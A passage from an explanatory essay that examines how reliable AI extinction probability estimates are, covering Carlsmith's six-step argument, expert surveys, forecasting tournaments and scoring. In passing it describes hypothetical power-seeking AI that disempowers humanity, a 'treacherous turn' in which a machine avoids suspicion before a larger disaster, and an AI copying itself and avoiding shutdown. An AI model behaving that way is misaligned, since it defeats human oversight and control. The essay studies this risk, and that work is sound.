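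The risk is also hard to estimate by extrapolating from small AI disasters to large ones. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe today's AI, not the later systems that people worry about.

Models work well for asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts too large for anyone to have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has comparable physics for AI. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less reliable,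 and it doesn't help them estimate whether people would stay in control.

That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't think a forecaster's past successes help. If somebody with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe him, because the two subjects have so little in common. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) similarly complains that we have to trust the source of a p(doom) instead of the method.

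Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on such forecasts without an explanation, but not to researchers or companies making them. Someone who quotes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people can decline the bet. But people have to obey laws, so a government that restricts them must give reasons, and if it relies on a forecaster's number, the forecaster has to supply those reasons. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. It would restrict particular companies and researchers, who would have no reason to accept it just because "an expert said 10%".

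AI as Normal Technology republished the essay in 2026 because p(doom) had become more prominent in public debate but, in the authors' view, no more rigorous. In a new preface, they say they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and that quantifying forecasts is generally good. They advise governments to choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

One reader objected in a comment on the original essay that the risk might also be high, in which case the policies could do good. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a footnote that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This is reasonable if building advanced AI is an ordinary liberty, like publishing a book. Someone who compares it to running a nuclear power station would put the burden on the builder, who exposes others to a danger they never agreed to. The principle that governments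 shouldn't act on beliefs that reasonable people reject can't settle this disagreement, because reasonable people also reject the belief that the danger is negligible.

### What the number is for

The economist Tim Harford wrote in the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that people make predictions for small talk, to get attention, to build a reputation and to make better decisions, and that only the last of these requires the prediction to be any good. He retells a story from *Prophecy* (2026), a book by the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, about an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. When the king asked the astrologer to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, an answer that kept him alive whether or not he could predict the future.

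Harford adds that even an accurate forecast can be useless. Planners at a maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but gave little thought to what form it would take. The forecast might have been exactly right and still have given no indication of laptops and games consoles. A correct p(doom) would have the same defect, since it wouldn't show what would go wrong or how to prevent it.

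Véliz goes further and thinks such forecasts can do harm. *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction* (2026), from her institute, the Institute for Ethics in AI, summarises her view that forecasts are tools that shape the future and are rarely neutral descriptions of it. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by our wishes, and that fear can paralyse people or make them hand power to whoever promises safety. This is plausible, though she offers no measurement of it in the interview.

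Véliz also argues that the published estimates vary widely because we are clueless. The spread shows that most of them must be wrong, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Véliz writes that the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth, which is also a forecast.

### Why nobody can keep score

Suppose Ana puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 1%, and Ben puts it at 20%. A common way to score forecasts is to count the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the forecast, and square the difference, so a lower score is better. If humanity survives, Ana scores 0.0001 (0.01 squared) and Ben scores 0.04 (0.2 squared). Ben's score is 400 times higher, and people would probably conclude that he was wrong.

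But Ben said we would probably survive. Ana gave survival a 99% probability and Ben gave it 80%, so survival favours Ana by a ratio of 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24 to 1. A listener who had trusted them equally should now put about 55% on Ana having had the better estimate and 45% on Ben. The listener learns very little from waiting ten years, and if humanity doesn't survive, no one will be left to compare the estimates.

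If one weather forecaster gave a 1% chance of rain every day and another gave 20%, it would be much easier to tell which was more accurate. After 14 dry days, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by almost 20 to 1. It would take 14 decades to get evidence that strong about Ana's and Ben's estimates, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that we could judge Ana and Ben by their records on other questions. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so he exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that with the squared-error score, it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster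 scored better. They conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration.

This conclusion is too strong. The number is so large because only about one question in a hundred exposes the flaw, and a tester could choose questions that do. If one forecaster gave each of 300 events a one-in-a-million chance, the other gave each a 1% chance, and none of them happened, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by about 20 to 1. So we could identify someone who habitually exaggerates rare dangers. But the 300 events would have to be ordinary rare ones, such as dam failures, and forecasting those well is little reason to trust someone's forecasts about superintelligence.

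### Carlsmith's chain of six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) shows how an explanation helps a listener evaluate a probability. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy, divided one path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six steps happen.

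The table gives his numbers, and adds two imaginary readers who agree with him on four steps and disagree on two.

| Step | Main considerations | Carlsmith | More worried reader | Less worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | His own forecast of AI progress | 65% | 65% | 65% |
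| There are strong incentives to build it | Planning is useful for many jobs, but collections of specialised tools might do them instead | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Avoiding AI that seeks power is much harder than building AI that does but still looks attractive to use | Developers don't directly control an AI's goals, but testing may expose many problems | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Such AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | Careless developers will use it, but earlier accidents may bring a response | 65% | 65% | 65% |
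| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | The situation would already be dire, but people might still recover control | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | He had not thought about this step very much | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | | About 5% | About 21% | About 0.3% |

The two readers' results differ 64-fold, even though they agree on four of the six steps. If they had given only their final figures, one might have thought the other was a fanatic. Because they can see each step, they know that they disagree about whether developers can avoid building AI that seeks power and whether people could recover after a disaster, and they can argue about those two questions.

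Readers given just the 5% estimate can say only that it sounds too high or too low. If they can see the chain of reasoning behind it, they can object to any of the six probabilities, the wording of a step, or the 2070 deadline. They can also see that the estimate isn't for extinction, since people who had lost all power might still be alive, and that it excludes deliberate misuse of AI.

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to estimate the probability of each step themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, arrived at a total of 0.5%, and Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, at 0.4%. Their totals were close, but their estimates for the steps differed. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% probability that power-seeking AI would be hard to avoid, while Garfinkel gave 15%, because he thought developers might find it easy to select for AI that doesn't seek power. Aschenbrenner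 was more hopeful about what would happen after things went wrong. He gave only 50% to the last step, partly because the AI's values might turn out to be better than ours. This difference would matter a lot to a government deciding whether to fund alignment research.

Smaller claims are also easier to test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) relates Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, for example that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim with experiments, but they can't test an overall probability such as 5% that way.

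The chain also shows how much new evidence should change the total. A reader in 2026 who thinks that the kind of AI described in the first step is now almost certain by 2070 could raise 65% to 95%, which gives about 7.5%. Even complete certainty about that step would give only 7.9%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to over 10%. Faster progress in AI could not fully explain the new figure, even with the percentage point or two he had suggested adding for power-seeking scenarios outside the chain, so he must have become more worried about at least one other step. The note gives no new numbers for the steps, so we can't tell which, and the revised estimate is closer to an unexplained number.

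### How an explained number can still mislead

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on his result. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also bias the estimate downward. Suppose a cautious person doesn't like to go above 80% for anything. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, but if he splits the same story into ten steps, he gets 11%. He may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, we would have learned that developers were careless and governments slow, which should make the next step look more likely.

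Soares, another reviewer, thought the chain should run the other way, listing everything that must go right for us to survive. If survival needs six things and each has an 80% chance, we have a 26% chance of surviving and a 74% chance of catastrophe. The same cautious 80% per step therefore gives a 26% or a 74% risk, depending on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to survival. Carlsmith knew about this problem and restated his argument with fewer steps and in terms of survival, though he doubted that this removed the bias. He also pointed out that guessing the total without the steps may hide how many things have to happen.

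An estimate calculated from a chain of claims can also include an unexplained step. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), the blogger Liam Robins recalls that the year before he had given probabilities to 11 claims and calculated a risk of about 37.5%. This seemed far too high to him, so he applied corrections for bias and other factors that his model had missed, and arrived at 3.38%. The corrections reduced the estimate about elevenfold, so they deserve at least as much scrutiny as the 11 claims. Two decimal places also suggest more precision than the method can provide. Readers can see these problems because Robins published his steps.

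A different problem, Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, is that averages mislead when someone's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. For example, a person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% has an average estimate of about 10%, although he is sure that the risk isn't 10%. Another person might say 10% because she thinks the risk is about 10%. They should accept the same bets on extinction, but he would gain much more from research that showed which of his two possibilities was true. Readers can't see this difference from the 10% figure alone.

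### The danger and the response to it

A single p(doom) also combines an estimate of how dangerous the technology is with a prediction of what people will do about it. Suppose one researcher thinks the risk would be 5% if governments cooperated and 60% if they didn't, and gives cooperation a 10% chance. Her p(doom) is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 60%, or about 55%. Another researcher thinks the risk is 55% whatever governments do. They give the same number even though she thinks cooperation would greatly reduce the risk and he thinks it would make no difference.

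In a footnote to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky call it defeatist to give a single probability of extinction, or p(doom). They fear that people will hear "we could prevent this but won't" as "we can't prevent this" and stop trying, which would make the forecast more likely to come true. They would rather have several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society. They don't show that this kind of defeatism is common, but a single number could indeed mean either thing. Soares and Yudkowsky are among the most alarmed people in the debate, yet they dislike p(doom) almost as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

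Low estimates have the same ambiguity. A reader commenting on an article by Richard Hanania pointed out that some optimists may be assuming that governments will restrict the technology in time. If so, their low estimates would not be a reason to avoid regulation, because they depend on regulation happening.

For other dangers, analysts avoid the confusion by first asking what would happen if nobody did anything. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that this is simple for asteroids, which don't depend on us, and possible for climate change, where we can imagine emissions continuing as usual. It is much harder for AI, because companies already try to make their products do what customers want, and some of that work is also safety work. Forecasters therefore have to state which efforts they assumed when estimating the probability.

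### Are bare numbers still better than nothing?

Defenders of p(doom) reply that we can't avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. Carlsmith writes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even if nobody makes a forecast. For example, suppose a pause in AI development would cost the world $1 trillion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If we value 8 billion lives at $1 million each, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, and the pause is worth $1 trillion if the risk is above 0.125%. A government that accepts these assumptions and still refuses to pause is acting as if the risk were below 0.125%.

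The reply is right, but it proves less than it seems to, because the decision also depends on what the pause would do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. If they are correct, a pause is a bad idea even if the risk is 50%, and rejecting it implies nothing about p(doom). But their belief is also an estimate, and in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, asks them how much restrictions would increase the risk.

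Hickman mainly argues that vague words hide disagreement. By "unlikely", one person may mean 5% and another 25%. She also gives an example in which forecasters did better than commentators. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, one magazine published an article saying that it probably wouldn't, and Al Jazeera published one saying that it would not. The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. The invasion had no obvious reference class either. But the question resolved within months, and satellites could photograph the troops, so the example is only weak evidence that forecasters can predict extinction well.

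One of her examples supports her argument better than she seems to have noticed. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, thinks a huge AI-enabled cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening, and would raise his estimate to one in a thousand if it did. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times his total. If he had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more concerned" instead, nobody could have caught the mistake.

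People can disagree while giving similar numbers too, as Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel did with their nearly equal totals. People also interpret the same number very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower. A percentage shows how likely the speaker thinks something is, but not whether 15% should worry us.

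In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander argues that a probability isn't meant to show how much the speaker knows, in response to the complaint that a bare number conceals how little that is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you suspect is biased without knowing which way. He also notes that people don't object when a professor of religion and a teenager both answer "I'm not sure" to whether God exists, although the professor has thought about it for much longer. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind an answer can ask.

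That is good advice for a conversation, but it is less useful to someone reading a headline, who can't ask questions and sees a figure in the same form as a weather forecast.

Alexander also compares "Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" to "climatologists believe global warming is real". In his view, neither is an argument, but both are useful pointers to arguments that convinced somebody who knows the subject. The comparison is limited because climatologists overwhelmingly agree with one another, while Bengio's fellow prizewinner LeCun puts the risk at under 0.01%. Hanania notes that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but there isn't one on this question. Bengio's number is a good reason to read what he has written, but not much of a reason to adopt 20% as one's own estimate.

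We may not need a precise probability to choose a policy. According to another comment under Hanania's article, a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because in either case we should try to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Soares and Yudkowsky likewise say that even a 5% chance would be ample reason to shut down the whole field.

The commenter is right about the $1 trillion pause, since 2% and 17% are both far above 0.125%. But a stricter ban that cost $50 trillion and also cut the risk by a tenth would be worth its price only if the risk were above 6.25%, so someone who believed 17% should support it and someone who believed 2% should oppose it. The reply therefore holds for cheap precautions but not for some expensive ones. It also doesn't answer LeCun, whose figure is too low to justify even the $1 trillion pause on these assumptions.

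Some people would object that $8,000 trillion is far too little for the whole human future. Counting everyone who might ever be born can make the loss so large that almost any probability of extinction justifies almost any measure to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. Under this reasoning, the p(doom) estimate hardly matters, since 0.001% would lead to the same policy as 50%.

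So an unexplained probability is better than a vague word, and it may be enough to justify precautions that require little sacrifice, if the listener has some reason to trust the speaker. It is a poor basis for a policy that requires large sacrifices and that many people will resist, because they will ask why they should believe the number.

### Questions to ask the speaker

A listener who gets the chance should ask:

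1. What exactly would happen? Would everyone die, or would people survive without control of their future?
2. By when? Even sceptics get this wrong. An Anthropic researcher said in September 2026 that the risk was over 10% "within the next decade", and both Shendruk and The Irish Times turned this into a risk by 2030, which more than doubles the risk per year. The time span can also account for part of a disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, that worried and sceptical forecasters differed less over longer periods.
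3. Does the number assume that somebody builds superintelligence? If so, how likely is that?
4. What does it assume that governments and companies will do, and what would it be if they did more, or nothing?
5. How did you get it? If there are steps, which one are you least sure about? Herrington (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, offers an online tree of the ways AI could cause disaster, in which people can set their own probabilities and see which assumptions matter most. A speaker who has never done anything like this can at least say so.
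6. Is it your own view, or have you already adjusted it towards other people's, as Hinton did?
7. How low or high could it reasonably be, and would you have said the same last month?
8. What do you want people to do about it, and would you still want that if the true figure were a tenth of yours?
9. What do you expect to see in the next two years that somebody who says 1% does not? This may be the most useful question, because we can check the answer while everyone is still alive.

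## Do expert surveys and forecasting tournaments give better numbers?

Surveys and tournaments show what informed people believe much better than interviews with technology leaders do, because the organisers ask many people the same question and report how they chose them. They are much less reliable as measures of the risk itself. Median estimates in the main studies range from 0.38% to 25%, and much of that spread comes from differences in whom the organisers asked and what they asked about.

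### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, about 17% of those invited. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the team invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and 2,778 people (15%) took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023.

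The fourth round ran in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The median estimate of the risk was 10%, with a quarter of the researchers putting it at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 18.3%.

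A median can double in a year without a big change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while just under half of the respondents say 10% or more, then jump to 10% once slightly more than half do. In the 2024 round, 51% said at least 10%. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, according to the journal version of the study by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. If roughly one researcher in ten had moved from 5% to 10%, that could have doubled the median.

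The answers were also 21 months old when they came out. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. Those researchers work for the technology leaders whose warnings the public has heard.

### Small changes of wording

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of some questions to see whether the wording matters. In 2022 and 2023, one version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in general. Another asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the narrower one.

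These estimates are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could bring about the outcome and so cannot be likelier than all the ways combined. Perhaps mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to imagine. Because people prefer round numbers, a modest shift in opinion would again have been enough to double the median.

A third version, in 2023, added a 100-year deadline, and its median was 5%, the same as for the version with no deadline. Researchers may think nearly all the danger falls within those 100 years, or many of them may have reported a general level of worry and paid little attention to the time span.

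Wording had a far larger effect on forecasts of when AI would match people. In the latest round, the researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The survey team doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. The gap was larger still in the previous round, when the date for occupations was 2116 (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi wondered whether some respondents expected people to keep machines out of at least one job. That might explain the gap, but it would mean those respondents were forecasting politics as well as technology.

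Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Without probability estimates, it is hard to say whether these researchers are more worried than the ones AI Impacts asked.

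### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Nine out of ten researchers invited to take the latest AI Impacts survey did not answer it. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 round against this objection. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that the survey would mention extinction. The team paid respondents, which gave unconcerned people a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people, the median was also 5%.

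This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% who gave such answers in the latest round would represent about 26% of all the researchers invited. The median would then be well under 10%, but many people in the field would still think the danger is more than negligible.

The same evidence also weakens the case for treating the respondents as experts. The survey let people who had thought very little about the subject choose the option "I can't remember thinking about this." If such people give the same median as everyone else, the median doesn't seem to depend on having studied the question. AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It values them mainly because they disprove the earlier claim that nobody who worked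 in AI was worried.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A survey respondent might spend a minute on the question about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants argued with each other from June to October 2022. They included 80 superforecasters, whose past forecasts had scored as unusually accurate, and 89 experts on AI and other dangers.

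The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments. They could change their forecasts throughout, and the organisers gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because the answers to questions about 2100 won't be known in time to award prizes. For distant questions, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict other participants' forecasts and earn more the closer they get. For example, a superforecaster who puts the risk at 1% but expects the experts' median to be 3% would be scored on the 3%. The hope is that someone who understands the arguments well enough to predict where careful people will end up is also a good judge of the question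 itself. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at this are also good at short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the method works for forecasts about the end of the century.

The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Individual forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%, leaving out the lowest and highest 5% and a few people who said exactly zero.

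Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He also found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the latest round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He thought many of the changes of mind may have been "the blind leading the blind." Other participants complained about low effort. One wrote that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and another saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. These are anecdotes, but they are a reason not to treat the tournament's results as the careful judgment of 169 people.

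### Why did the two groups disagree?

Part of the difference probably comes from who the experts were. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts may have known more about AI, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried.

The organisers may also have influenced the answers by giving participants a list of seven earlier estimates to read, four of which were exactly 5%. People who are unsure of a number tend to stay near one they have just seen. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had not dared to go above the estimates of people well known for worrying about it. If experts were more susceptible to this than superforecasters, it would help explain the gap.

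The form of a question can greatly affect the answer. When the organisers asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% in one version and one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, in another that asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Experts' answers presumably depend less on the question's form, but most surveys of experts also ask for percentages, and someone who means "very unlikely" may write 1 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 100 without intending the number literally.

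The two groups also disagreed about the world. Superforecasters doubted that AI would become very powerful this century. In a survey after the tournament, they put the risk at about 0.2%, or 1% if they assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative arrived by 2070. Doubts about progress therefore explain part of their scepticism, but even the higher estimate is well below the experts' 3%. Some forecasters thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions live in remote places and a machine would have little reason to spend effort hunting them down. That argument does not make it less likely that humanity permanently loses control, an outcome that the AI Impacts question includes but the tournament's question did not.

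Superforecasters took the danger seriously despite their low estimates. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Pairing sceptics with the worried

The Institute followed this up with a smaller study of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The Institute asked them to look for the facts they disagreed on rather than try to persuade each other.

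They searched for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent testing group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe about the risk if they learned it was true. By these estimates, learning the answer to one of the best questions would close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

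Both groups therefore expected to still disagree in 2030, whatever happened in the meantime. This makes their disagreement unusually hard to settle with evidence and suggests that better discussion in the first tournament would not have helped much.

The two groups came closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. This question covered a broader set of outcomes as well as a longer period, so we can't attribute all of the agreement to the longer period. Still, the sceptics, who put the risk this century at 0.12%, thought AI could cause serious harm much later.

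### Asking people who work on AI safety

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

| Group | Date | People in the study | Response rate | Outcome | Median |
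|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 80 | – | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Some of the 89 experts | – | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | – | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

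People rarely spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible, so a group of AI safety leaders will give high estimates whether or not the danger is great. The least worried of them gave 5%, while a quarter of the AI Impacts researchers gave 1% or less. The organisers acknowledged this selection effect. One critic added that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for holding similar views and had circulated memos by prominent members of the same community, so that the survey mostly amplified existing voices.

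A group selected for worry can still be right, just as oncologists are selected for thinking that cancer matters and are right that it does. But we can't tell from the 25% figure whether the group's worry is justified or only reflects how its members were selected, and it would be a mistake to treat the figure as independent confirmation of the AI Impacts result.

The question also wasn't limited to AI, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% and considered permanent disempowerment the larger danger, but thought it might not be bad.

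This problem is worse in journalists' interviews. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. A viewer who watched all 12 conversations could easily conclude that most staff at these companies agree with the interviewees.

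### Do experts worry more when they know more?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. He asked them to rate how well they knew various technical ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, but he didn't ask for a probability.

Most of them (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% also agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it.

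Field found that 63% of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that survival and resources help a machine reach almost any goal. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among those familiar with research on how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

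Field's preferred explanation is that many sceptics haven't met the arguments and would worry more if they had. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while people who think the subject is nonsense see no reason to. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most recruited through an AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms well and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could have produced part of the link between familiarity and concern by themselves.

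The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

Field did run a test that could help separate the two explanations. He randomly gave respondents one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. If learning the arguments raises concern, people who read the warnings should have become more worried than those who read the news article. He found no clear difference. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, so the test would have missed anything but a large effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for knowing a subject.

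In the AI Impacts survey, people who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median no lower than everyone else's, which also counts somewhat against Field's explanation. Both explanations are probably true of some people, and a study that followed researchers for several years could show which is true of more.

### Forecasting disasters small enough to check

Some forecasters have turned to questions whose answers can be checked against events. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook asks AI forecasters about smaller disasters that people could observe. A survey of 272 experts, cited by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, similarly asked how likely AI was to cause mass casualties or losses of more than $100 billion by 2030. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the experts put the chance of such harm at 21.5% from AI that acquires dangerous capabilities and 12.8% from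 false information.

The advantage of forecasting smaller disasters, such as mass casualties by 2030, is that we will know by 2031 whether they happened. With many such questions, we could also find out whose probabilities are reliable, which we can't do for extinction. These forecasts can also set an upper limit on the risk of extinction. Anything that killed everyone would count as mass casualties, so someone who gives mass casualties by 2030 a 2% chance can't consistently give extinction by 2030 a 5% chance.

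An upper limit still leaves room for very different estimates, though. Two people might both correctly forecast the number of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks in the next five years and still differ a hundredfold on the probability of extinction. Forecasting cyberattacks takes knowledge of criminals, companies and current software, while the risk of extinction depends on whether a machine far more capable than us would turn against us and whether we could stop it. No number of cyberattacks would test either question. If Bostrom's treacherous turn is possible, small disasters might even become rarer shortly before a large one, because the machine would be avoiding suspicion.

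If a forecaster has predicted small disasters well, we should therefore trust their view of the next few years, and perhaps their view of the first steps in an argument like Carlsmith's, which concern whether people will build such machines. That record is much weaker evidence that they are right about the later steps.

### Forecasters have underestimated AI

Most of the forecasts that can already be checked are about how fast AI improves, and several predicted slower progress than occurred. In the tournament, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost about $35 million, and experts expected $65 million. GPT-4 probably cost around $60 million, and OpenAI had finished it before the tournament ended. Superforecasters expected an AI to first reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030, but it happened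 in July 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that by the end of 2024, a model had already beaten the median end-of-2025 forecast from a later survey about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

We should be a little careful with this record. Early results tend to favour people who expected more progress, because forecasts of slow progress can fail within a year, often sooner than forecasts of fast progress. Mathematics is also a subject in which AI has done especially well.

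Even so, it weakens one reason for the superforecasters' low estimates, their belief that AI wouldn't become very powerful soon. Their own conditional forecast suggests that someone who became certain AGI would arrive by 2070, but agreed with them about everything else, would go from about 0.2% to 1%. That is still far below what most of the technology leaders have said. To get to 10%, a superforecaster would also have to think such a machine was more likely to kill everyone.

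Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) regularly ask a large group of experts for forecasts about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, they found that the vast majority of these forecasts predict much slower progress than the leaders, who warn that superintelligence is imminent. Experts have repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress, so their forecasts are weaker evidence against the leaders than they would otherwise be. But the experts' past errors aren't evidence for the leaders either, since progress can be faster than the experts expected and still much slower than the leaders predicted.

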